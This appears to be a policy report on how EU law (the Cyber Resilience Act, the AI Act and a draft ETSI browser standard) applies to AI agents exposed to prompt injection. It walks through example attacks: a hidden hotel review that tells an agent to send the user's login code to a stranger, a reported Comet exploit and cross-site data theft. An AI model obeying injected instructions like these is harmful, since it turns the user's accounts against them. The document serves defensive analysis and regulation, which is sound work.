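# Lifecycle security obligations for AI agents that act on untrusted web content

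## How a web page can redirect an AI agent, and what product-security law does

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. Agentic browsers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome with Gemini, have a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them for the user. Much of what the agent reads is untrusted content, meaning pages, reviews, emails and documents that neither its user nor its manufacturer wrote, and that an attacker may have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in that content and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. A hijacked agent is one carrying out the attacker's instruction instead of its user's.

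Lifecycle security obligations are legal duties that cover a product from design through testing, release, monitoring and updates to withdrawal. Nobody has found a complete defense against prompt injection, so some of the risk remains whatever an AI agent's manufacturer does. This makes it difficult to say what those duties should require for agents.

For example, a user might ask the agent in a logged-in browser to compare hotel prices for a weekend trip. A stranger has hidden text in a guest review on one hotel's page, where the agent reads it but the user can't see it. The text contains instructions to open the user's email, find a login code and send it to the stranger.

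In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated a very similar attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in *Agentic Browser Security*. They hid text in a Reddit comment, and the user only had to press the button that summarises a page. Comet then looked up the user's email address, triggered a one-time login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail account and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days of their report.

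### The agent loop

Every agent runs on a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the hotel agent follows the same pattern:

1. The user types a request. The agent's software adds it to a prompt that already holds the manufacturer's instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model produces either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening a hotel's page.
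3. The software carries out the tool call.
4. The software appends the result to the prompt, in this case the text of the page with its reviews.
5. The model receives the longer prompt and produces the next action. The loop runs until the model produces an answer instead of another tool call.

The stranger's review enters the prompt at step 4. Bolin explains that each new prompt begins with the old one, and that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The review therefore stays in the prompt alongside the user's request at every later step, even after the agent has moved on to other sites. Some agents also keep a memory between tasks. Roesner, one of the researchers behind a study of seven agentic browsers, told the University of Washington that some agents mixed information from different sites in that memory, probably while compressing it, so the record of where a stored instruction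 came from can be lost.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, makes the same division as Bolin. Claude requests a click or a keystroke, and the developer's application performs it. Ordinary code can therefore block a requested action before the application performs it.

### Why the model follows the wrong text

Software turns the whole prompt into tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words, before the model processes it. The user's request and the stranger's review arrive as one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside a language model, "only ever 'next token'".

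Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the prompt in a role label (system, user, tool output and so on) and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. The model should treat tool output, which includes web pages, as information and never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity follows these labels. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise each label's effect on that activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the probe could not learn from style. They then gave the model text that read like a user's request but carried the label for tool output. In one model, the text's style overrode its label, and the probe rated it 87.6% user text and 9.3% tool output.

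Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but they also tested causation more directly. When they had another model remove the imitated style from one kind of injected text but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Probes need access to a model's internals, so the probe evidence comes from open-weight models. Closed models are unlikely to work very differently, but only their makers can check.

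Could better training remove the problem? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot do so completely. Imagine an ideal detector that looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted source, when trusted and untrusted are equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

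½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At a TV of 0.98 the ideal detector still errs once in a hundred cases. Some overlap is certain at the point where text enters the model, because the word "email" becomes the same numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where context has altered those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, so their result is somewhat weaker than their word "impossible" suggests. For the hotel user an average error rate would in any case be too comforting a figure: an attacker does not write average text, but looks for wording that falls in the overlap.

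The theorem applies only when the model processes trusted and untrusted text together and makes the security decision. It doesn't cover a separate program that decides whether to allow each tool call.

### Borrowed permissions

A model that misreads a review in a chat window produces a bad summary, but the hotel agent can do more damage because it works with the user's accounts. Security engineers have long called such a program a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. Here, the stranger has no access to the user's mailbox except through the agent. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable".

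OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test attack. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to probe its own browser placed an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found that email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

In an ordinary browser, a hostile review could not reach the mailbox, because a browser rule called the same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's data. The rule treats two pages as the same site only if the scheme (http or https), host name and port number in their addresses all match.

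The same-origin policy dates from 1995 and restricts scripts, the small programs that pages run in the browser. It has never stopped a person from copying an account number from one tab and pasting it into another, and it doesn't stop an agent that acts as the user from doing the same. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that an agent can carry data between sites without any attacker. If a page displays part of another site in a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise everything visible into a text box, the first site receives the second site's data.

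A user's exposure depends heavily on the product. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. Four of them (Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) read content that a page had embedded from other sites. The researchers carried out a data theft on Atlas and found the preconditions for one in the other three. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in products of this design, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Firefox's AI mode was the least risky of the seven but could also do the least. Preventing an agent from moving between sites reduces the risk but also rules out tasks such as comparing hotels.

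### Who controls what

| Party | In the hotel case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (the "provider" in the EU AI Act) | The company that puts the browser and its agent on the market under its own name | The agent's tools, the sites it may open, the moments when it must ask the user, and updates |
| Model supplier | The company whose language model the agent runs on | The model's training, and when a model version changes or ends |
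| Deployer | The user's employer, if this is a work trip and the employer provides the agent | Which staff and which accounts the agent serves, and its settings |
| User | The traveller | The request, the accounts left logged in, and any approvals |
| Website operator | The booking site that hosts the review | What visitors can post, and how quickly it comes down |
| Attacker | The stranger | The wording of one review |

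The manufacturer and the model supplier are sometimes one company, as with OpenAI and Atlas. When they are separate, control over a single defence can be split between them. By default, Anthropic scans what the computer use tools return and steers Claude to check suspicious instructions, but a developer building a product on Claude can ask Anthropic to turn that protection off. Anthropic also leaves it to the developer to keep Claude away from sensitive data, inform users of the risks and obtain their consent.

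The booking site in the example is not malicious. Wang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who controls a whole page from one who can only post on someone else's. Because of the second kind, a site's good reputation is a poor guide to safety. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists user reviews among the injection routes that Google plans for. Users can follow OpenAI's advice to work logged out where possible and to read confirmation requests carefully, which helps but still requires them to judge a risk they cannot see.

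### How prompt injection differs from an ordinary bug

Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so the database can never treat that text as a command. A developer can find the line of code that mixed the command with the visitor's text, rewrite it, and confirm that the attack no longer works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this remedy does not work for prompt injection because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that distinguishes code from data.

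The hotel agent's software can fetch the page, build the prompt and carry out the tool call exactly as its programmers intended and still send the login code to the stranger, so no single line of its code is faulty.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on chance, because models generate their output by sampling from probabilities. The same review may fail against the agent many times and then work, and a slightly reworded review may do better. A failed attack in testing therefore gives some evidence about the attack's success rate but doesn't show that the agent is safe. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's guidance for people who build browser agents, concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself and adds that attacks on the live web are increasing.

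Fixes have reduced the risk of prompt injection but not eliminated it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, it reported that improved safeguards had cut the success rate of its in-house attacker from 7.6% to 1.4%, but said that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". Perplexity shipped a first fix for Comet two days after the report, and a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. A test in mid-August suggested that the hole had been closed, but after publication Chaikin and Sahib found that it had not been fully closed. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will never be fully "solved".

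Much of an agent is conventional software, and a missing check there can be repaired like any other bug. If the manufacturer meant to bar the agent from email during a hotel search and the check does not run, a developer can find the faulty code and correct it. Pant and colleagues take some encouragement from the buffer overflow, an older flaw in which a computer runs data as if it were code. Engineers contained it over roughly three decades by layering partial defences. But checks outside the model have limits. A ban on opening email would stop the theft of the login code, but not a review that leads the agent to rank one hotel first, because ranking hotels is the task.

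### What product-security law does

Criminal law applies to the stranger who wrote the review, if they can be found, while product-security law puts duties on the company that sells the product. The most developed example is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, which sets security duties for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers carry the main duties, and importers and distributors carry secondary ones, according to Froge's *The Cyber Resilience Act Is Rewriting the Rules of Digital Products Safety*. Giving manufacturers the main duties is a sensible starting point for agents because, of the parties in the hotel case, the manufacturer decides whether an agent that is reading reviews can open a mailbox at all. However, the manufacturer may have bought the model from another company, in which case it is responsible for a component whose training it does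 not control.

Product-security law also covers the whole life of the product. Article 13 of the CRA, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024), requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks and act on the results at every stage from planning and design to delivery and maintenance. A single inspection at the point of sale would work poorly for agents, because attackers can post a new malicious review at any time afterwards.

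The law requires a sound process rather than flawless software. The CRA's first annex, reprinted in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and a set of processes for handling vulnerabilities. A product can meet that standard despite a weakness that has no cure, whereas a demand for zero flaws would amount to a ban. But unless someone specifies what to measure and against what, a manufacturer could call almost any remaining attack success rate "appropriate". A regulator could borrow a stricter reading from David C's article, under which a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model. For the hotel agent, that might mean selling it without access to email.

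Each stage in the life of an agent raises a question that conventional software mostly does not:

| Life stage | Question for agents |
|---|---|
| Design | What should the agent be unable to do, whatever text it reads? |
| Testing | How many attacks, and how inventive, must a test include before a low success rate means anything? |
| Release | How much remaining risk is acceptable, and what must users and deployers know about it? |
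| Monitoring | How can a manufacturer tell a hijacked agent from an obedient one when both act through the user's account? |
| Updates | Do the old test results still hold after a change of model or a new tool? |
| Withdrawal | What happens to the agent's logins and stored memory once nobody maintains its defences? |

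## Which agents the law covers and how compliance is shown

The CRA's duties apply to "products with digital elements". Whether a hotel-booking agent counts as one depends on whether its maker supplies it as a browser, an extension, a desktop program or a website. The form also affects whether the manufacturer or an outside assessor checks the agent's security before release. Makers of agentic browsers currently face the stricter procedure, outside assessment, because the draft European standard for browsers excludes those with AI agents.

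### Structure and dates

The CRA's articles set out how a manufacturer applies the essential cybersecurity requirements in Annex I. The manufacturer must assess the product's risks, design and test it accordingly, write technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. After release, it must handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period and report those that attackers are exploiting.

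These duties take effect in stages. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the reporting duties from 11 September 2026 and most others from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties already apply to agents on sale today, including those that went on sale before the duties began. The other duties will apply to a product released before 11 December 2027 only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. Manufacturers update agents so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

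On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on applying the CRA, C(2026) 5252. It runs to more than 80 pages (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) and includes 67 practical examples (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the CRA means. But the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the law and the independent assessors, called notified bodies, will probably start from the Commission's reading.

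### What counts as a product

Article 2 of the CRA covers hardware and software that a company supplies on the EU market in the course of business, free or paid, if the intended or reasonably foreseeable use involves a connection to a device or network. Every agent that reads web pages connects to a network, so whether the law covers it depends on whether the maker supplies a product or only a service.

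A product includes its "remote data processing", meaning processing at a distance that the product needs to perform one of its functions, using software that the manufacturer designed or had designed under its own responsibility.

The law clearly covers an agentic browser, because the user installs it and it connects to the internet. If the manufacturer runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does for Atlas, that processing is also part of the product, because the agent would not work without it.

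An agent built as a browser extension is a separate product from the browser. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), a draft from one of Europe's standards bodies, defines an extension as an application that runs within the browser but is distinct from it. The CRA covers software components that a company places on the market separately, even if they work only inside another product. The extension's maker is therefore a manufacturer and can't leave its duties to the browser's maker.

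A desktop agent, which the user installs to work with files, email and other programs, is covered for the same reason as the browser.

It is harder to tell whether the CRA covers an agent offered only as a cloud service. The user reaches the agent through a website, and it works in a browser on the maker's servers. Those servers would count as remote data processing if they supported a product, but the maker has supplied none, so on the wording of the definition the service falls outside the CRA. The law's recitals support this reading. They include cloud functions that serve a product, such as the remote control of a smart-home device, and leave cloud services in general to the NIS2 Directive, which governs the security of organisations in important sectors. NIS2 exempts most small companies, so a start-up with a cloud-only agent may have no security duties under either law.

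This way out is narrow. If the start-up adds a phone app, the app is a product, and the agent on the servers becomes part of it because the app could not book a hotel without it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's summary, the Commission's guidance likewise extends the CRA to remote components that a product needs in order to work. The law firm Noerr lists software as a service and use cases for remote processing among the guidance's topics, so a company unsure whether it is covered has official examples to compare itself with. Coverage does not depend on the danger to the user, since a hijacked cloud agent with access to the user's mailbox can send the stranger a login code just as a local one can.

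The definition also raises a difficulty for manufacturers that buy their model from another company. A company that builds a browser around a purchased model did not design that model, and the supplier probably did not design it under the browser maker's responsibility. If so, the model's processing is not part of the product, even though the model is the component that reads and follows the malicious review. The manufacturer is still responsible for the result, because the CRA requires it to choose third-party components carefully and assess the risks of the whole product. In practice, the law can apply to the manufacturer's choice of model and the limits it builds around that model, but not to the model's training.

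### Core functionality and product classes

Every product in scope must meet the same essential requirements, in proportion to its risks. The product's class determines which conformity assessment the manufacturer may use. Most products belong to a default group whose manufacturers may assess conformity themselves. The CRA applies stricter procedures to "important" products, which it divides into Class I and the stricter Class II, and to "critical" products.

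*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each category of important and critical product, and a product belongs to a category only if its core functionality matches the description. The regulation's main example is a smartphone news app with an embedded browser. An embedded browser supplied separately is an important product, but including one does not make the news app a browser, so the app avoids the stricter procedure. Its manufacturer must still show that the whole app, including the browser, is secure.

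A product's category depends on its core functionality. An operating system therefore remains an operating system when its maker adds a calculator. A smartphone contains an operating system and often a password manager, but neither is its core functionality, so it generally belongs to neither category.

The European Commission's description of Class I covers standalone and embedded browsers and expressly includes "browsers with AI agent integration". Neither the description nor the ETSI draft defines that phrase, but the guide *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists features that could be used to define it. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself and adjusts its plan to the results. Comet would fit this list because the software behind its summarise button could open the user's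 Gmail account, whereas a browser that could only summarise pages would not. An authority should therefore consider what the software can do rather than how the maker labels the button.

An agent that runs as a browser extension probably belongs to the default group, because no category describes what it mainly does. The browser category describes software that lets people "access, render, and interact with web content", typically with its own browser engine, while an extension relies on the engine of the browser it runs in. Extensions are not automatically exempt, since the Class I category for password managers expressly includes those that come as browser extensions.

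A desktop agent is in a similar position to the news app because browsing is only one of its abilities, even if it opens web pages in an embedded browser. The Class I category for smart-home virtual assistants is a closer fit because it describes products that process "demands, tasks or questions based on natural language prompts". But the category's name limits it to the smart home, so it probably excludes an agent that handles files and email, though it may include one whose main purpose is to run a household.

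| Form of the agent | Does the CRA cover it? | Likely class | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic browser | Yes | Important, Class I | A notified body, unless a suitable standard, common specification or certificate becomes available |
| Browser extension | Yes | Default | The manufacturer |
| Desktop agent | Yes | Default, unless its core functionality matches a listed category | The manufacturer |
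| Cloud service with no app or other software product | Probably not | None | Nobody under the CRA |

These classes are a poor guide to how exposed a user is to prompt injection. Comet, a browser, and Claude for Chrome, an extension, showed the same weakness in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, yet Comet's maker will need an outside assessor and Anthropic probably won't. The rule is predictable, though, since a manufacturer can usually tell a product's class from what it is for. The European Commission also states that manufacturers must carry out a comprehensive risk assessment whether or not their product is classed as important or critical.

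### The draft browser standard and its exclusion

The manufacturer of a Class I product can normally avoid an outside assessor by following a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements it covers. ETSI is writing the standard for browsers, EN 304 617. The August 2026 draft pairs each technical requirement with a test and a pass or fail verdict.

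The draft's scope clause quotes in full the Commission's description of browsers, which mentions AI agent integration, but the clause's last sentence puts browsers with AI agent integration out of scope without giving a reason. *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN 304-617* (2026), from W3C, the main standards body for the web, records that a participant at a March 2026 meeting asked whether the definition covered agentic products, and another replied by reading out the same description. An April draft, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for web browsers* (2026), listed an annex section on "Products with unhandled risks", but the August draft has no such annex.

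The draft's technical content suggests a likely reason. Its list of threats includes failures to keep sites separate, malicious scripts, spoofed permission prompts, network attacks and a compromised operating system, but not prompt injection. Its same-origin policy requirements concern what pages and their scripts can learn. For example, a browser must limit what a page can find out about content it embeds from another site. An agentic browser could pass all of these tests even if its agent read the embedded content and typed it into a form on the outer page.

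This makes the exclusion defensible. If ETSI had simply included agentic browsers, their manufacturers could have claimed a presumption of conformity based on tests that didn't cover the agent. But the exclusion leaves these manufacturers with no standard to follow, and it could affect many products. Read literally, the clause excludes the whole browser, not just the agent. That would include Chrome with Gemini, so Google might not be able to use the standard for the world's most widely used browser. A manufacturer might offer a separate edition without the agent, but the draft does not explain whether switching the agent off would be enough.

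The draft's general provision on novel features can't bring agentic browsers back into scope, because the scope clause expressly excludes them. The provision requires a product that starts from an ordinary browser and adds novel features to mitigate the risks of those features, possibly by following other harmonised standards. ETSI applies this to derivative browsers, which reuse the code of an existing browser project, and notes that most browsers on the market are derivatives of a few such projects. An agentic browser fits that description well, but the presumption of conformity applies only "within the limits of the scope of the present document".

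The draft can still save a manufacturer some work by letting the maker of a derivative browser reuse security evidence from the original project, if the property in question is unchanged and the evidence matches the version the maker ships. A company that adds an agent to an open-source browser could take the same approach with its assessor. It could rely on existing evidence for encryption, updates and script isolation, and concentrate its testing on what the agent changes.

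The draft also contains a method for scoring risks, which a manufacturer might borrow for its own assessment. For each threat, the manufacturer averages a set of likelihood scores and a set of impact scores, each running up to 9, and multiplies the two averages:

risk = average likelihood × average impact

The maximum score is 81. Scores up to 25 are low, 26 to 50 medium, and 51 or more high. The whole product takes the level of its highest-scoring threat. In the draft's worked example, a failure of separation between sites scores 53.6, which is high.

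This method can mislead when applied to prompt injection. One of the eight likelihood scores is the attacker's skill, from 1 for no technical skill to 9 for the ability to penetrate secured systems. In its example, ETSI gives a 9 because the attack requires advanced skills. If a manufacturer keeps the example's other scores for prompt injection but gives skill a 1, because anyone can write a hotel review, the result falls to about 46, which is only medium. The method therefore rates an attack that requires less skill as a smaller risk. A manufacturer can avoid this by assuming a skilled attacker in every case, which would be the safer reading of the draft's instruction to assume the worst-case attacker. But two companies could follow the method honestly and report different levels of risk for the same agent.

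In August 2026 ETSI submitted the draft for a combined public enquiry and vote. According to W3C's *Other Spec Review* (2026), W3C's web architecture review group closed its review on 25 November because it could not submit comments through ETSI's system. Even if the vote succeeds, the standard will give a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. As of 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission had cited no CRA standard for any kind of product. The presumption would not cover agentic browsers unless ETSI widened the standard's scope before citation.

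### What Article 32 requires without a standard

Under Article 32 of the CRA, the manufacturer of a Class I product may assess the product itself if it fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European cybersecurity certificate that cover the essential requirements. If these do not exist or the manufacturer applies them only in part, it must have a notified body assess the uncovered requirements.

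Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. A certificate has to come from an EU certification scheme at the assurance level "substantial" or higher. The EU has a scheme based on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of products. A certificate helps only with the requirements it covers, so a certificate for a browser's encryption, for example, would not show whether the browser's agent is safe.

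General standards for all products might eventually fill some of the gap. CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards bodies, are preparing a series numbered EN 40000, which includes a common vocabulary and a set of principles for cyber resilience. ETSI's August draft still cited both documents without a version or date because they had not yet been published. A manufacturer could in principle combine these standards to cover every requirement, but standards written for all connected products are unlikely to specify how many prompt injections an agent must resist.

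A manufacturer that needs a notified body can choose between two procedures:

- In an EU-type examination, the notified body examines the technical documentation and a specimen of the product, and certifies the design. The manufacturer then ensures that what it supplies matches the certified type, and tells the notified body about changes that could affect compliance.
- In full quality assurance, the notified body approves the manufacturer's system for designing, testing and maintaining its products. It then audits that system periodically, while the manufacturer assesses the individual products.

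Quality assurance probably suits agents better, because a manufacturer may change the model or the tools several times a year. But it requires mature internal processes, which a large browser company is likely to have but a ten-person company is unlikely to have.

In either procedure, the assessor has no agreed standard and must judge the agent directly against the CRA's requirement for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. One assessor might accept a browser whose agent falls for 1% of test attacks, and another might reject it. A manufacturer could reasonably prefer a strict standard to this uncertainty, because it would know what to design for.

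### Open source and the small agent maker

As an exception for free and open-source software, Article 32(5) of the CRA lets manufacturers of open-source products in an important category assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation when they place the products on the market. The product itself must be open source, so a closed agentic browser built on an open-source engine does not qualify. It is less clear whether an open-source browser that relies on another company's closed model qualifies, and the answer may depend on whether the model counts as part of the product.

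Publishing the documentation has a particular disadvantage for agents, because the manufacturer's risk assessment and test results could show an attacker which kinds of injected text the agent handles badly. But outside researchers could also use the documentation to find weaknesses that the manufacturer missed. Whether publishing is worthwhile depends on how much of the agent's security comes from fixed limits, which still work when an attacker knows about them, and how much comes from the model's training.

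The CRA does not cover open-source projects that nobody supplies commercially. Organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use, without selling it themselves, have lighter duties as "stewards".

Consider a company of ten people that has built a closed agentic browser on an open-source engine and buys its model from a larger supplier. It has four realistic options before December 2027:

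- It can keep the product as it is and pay a notified body. The CRA requires assessors to take the needs of small companies into account when setting fees, but the company also has to prepare the documentation and wait for the result.
- It can release the browser as open source, publish the documentation and assess itself.
- It can turn the agent into an extension for someone else's browser, which probably moves it to the default group.
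- It can offer the agent only through a website, which probably takes it out of the CRA.

Only the first option brings in an outside assessor, and none of the others makes the agent harder to hijack. An extension does benefit from the host browser's isolation and permission controls, so a company too small to maintain a secure browser may be wise to choose one. But a company that changes only the packaging gets the same legal benefit. The Commission named small companies as the priority audience for its July guidance. Examples can help these companies identify their product's class, but they can't replace the missing standard.

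### When the AI Act also applies

The EU's other main law for agents, the AI Act, classifies AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It therefore covers both cloud-only and installed agents. Its cybersecurity requirements apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, which do not include a general agent that compares hotels.

An agent can be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent sold to read job applications and rank candidates falls under recruitment. Some systems in these areas are exempt from the high-risk category because they perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by date, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before release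 and register the system.

A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets a general agent to rank job applicants, for example, takes on the provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the original provider in such cases to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Makers of general agents have an obvious reason to put that exclusion in their terms, and the employer would then have to prove, without their help, the security of a product it did not build.

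The amended law also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This could help a small agent maker that cannot inspect the model it uses, although the law does not give it any more bargaining power.

The second route into the high-risk class is product safety. It applies to an AI system that is a product covered by certain EU laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The European Parliament and Council narrowed this route, so systems that only assist users, automate tasks or add convenience, without a safety role, no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Most browser agents will fall outside this route. Assessment by a notified body under the CRA doesn't make an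 agentic browser high-risk, because the CRA is not one of the product laws that trigger this classification.

### Article 15 and the link between the two laws

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its cybersecurity paragraph requires them to resist outsiders who try "to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The paragraph mentions attacks on training data, inputs designed to make a model err and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction that makes a recruitment agent rank one applicant first alters the system's output as the paragraph describes.

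The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, to support this article. Complying with it gives no presumption of conformity until the final version is cited in the Official Journal.

Many high-risk agents will fall under both the CRA and the AI Act, and Article 12 of the CRA prevents the same security requirements from being assessed twice. A high-risk system is treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the CRA's essential requirements and its EU declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level of protection Article 15 demands. The AI Act also contains this rule. The manufacturer must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

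The link runs only from the CRA to the AI Act, so a cloud-only recruitment agent outside the CRA has to meet Article 15 directly. For an agentic browser, the missing standard matters here too. The AI Act lets most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves and requires a notified body only for some biometric systems. But Article 12 of the CRA preserves that law's stricter procedure for important products that require it. The maker of an agentic browser for recruiters could therefore need a notified body for cybersecurity, even while assessing its own compliance with the AI Act's other high-risk requirements.

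Assessors will need expertise that few of them have had reason to build yet. When a notified body applies for designation under the AI Act, it must now use a list of codes to specify the types of AI it is competent to assess. The European Parliament and Council placed "Agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies, separate from the one for generative AI. The separation reflects the fact that testing an agent takes different skills from testing a chatbot. The code applies to designation under the AI Act, not under the CRA.

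The two laws also have different supervisors. National authorities enforce the CRA, but under the amended AI Act, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would normally supervise OpenAI's Atlas, while a national authority would normally supervise a similar browser built on an unrelated company's model.

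The amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements, which were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. The legislators' reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready. *AI Agents Under EU Law* appeared in April, before this change, so readers should take the dates from the amended law:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | CRA rules on notified bodies |
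| 11 September 2026 | CRA reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining CRA requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for systems that are high-risk through product-safety law (Annex I) |

High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply to them must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An employer that buys a recruitment agent in 2027 may therefore get one that never had to meet Article 15, and should ask the provider for its security evidence before giving the agent access to applicants' files.

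## Limits built into the agent's design

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious review, so a manufacturer's most dependable protection is to limit what the agent can do if it follows the instructions in one. Part I of Annex I to the CRA sets general design requirements but doesn't prescribe such limits for agents, so each manufacturer has to work out what the requirements mean for software that reads strangers' text and acts through its user's accounts.

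### What the CRA's design requirements could mean for agents

The requirements apply "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's risk assessment. Annex VII (official text on EUR-Lex) requires the manufacturer to document how the requirements apply and how the product's software components fit together. An assessor can therefore ask how the agent's limits work, as well as how the agent performed in tests.

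Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces a requirement that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". If prompt injection in general counted as such a vulnerability, no company could sell a web agent in the EU. A more workable reading would count only known ways of turning an injection into harm, such as a page that gets the agent to read the user's mailbox. Compliance would then depend largely on the agent's design, because an attacker can't exploit mailbox access that the agent doesn't have. The requirement does not apply yet, so no authority has had to choose between the two readings.

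The other main requirements translate more easily:

| Annex I requirement | What it could mean for a web agent | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure default settings | The agent starts logged out, with memory off and confirmations on | It compares prices without using the traveller's accounts |
| Access control | The agent has its own permissions, narrower than the user's | It can open hotel sites but not the mailbox |
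| Data minimisation | The agent receives only the data that the current task needs | It gets the dates and the budget |
| Small attack surface | The agent reads fewer kinds of content and has fewer tools | It skips text that the user can't see |
| Limiting the effect of incidents | The software caps spending and prefers steps that the user can undo | It can make a refundable reservation within the budget |

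A secure default protects users only until they change it. In Atlas's agent mode, for example, the setting for access to logged-in accounts persists, so a choice the user makes for one booking also applies to the next task.

The wording on data minimisation leaves a loophole. As cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces it, the product may process only data necessary for its "intended purpose", and a manufacturer could describe that purpose as doing anything the user can do online. Judging necessity task by task would close the loophole. In an example from the agentic AI guidance of the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could ask the organiser instead of downloading the whole list. Similarly, an agent booking a hotel can ask the user for the travel dates instead of searching the inbox.

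### How data moves through an agent

To choose limits, a manufacturer first needs to know which paths data can take. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security company published in January 2026 after attacking several unnamed products, divides an agentic browser into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
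- third-party servers, usually including the model
- browsing origins, meaning the websites where the user has private data
- the external network, which includes the attacker's pages.

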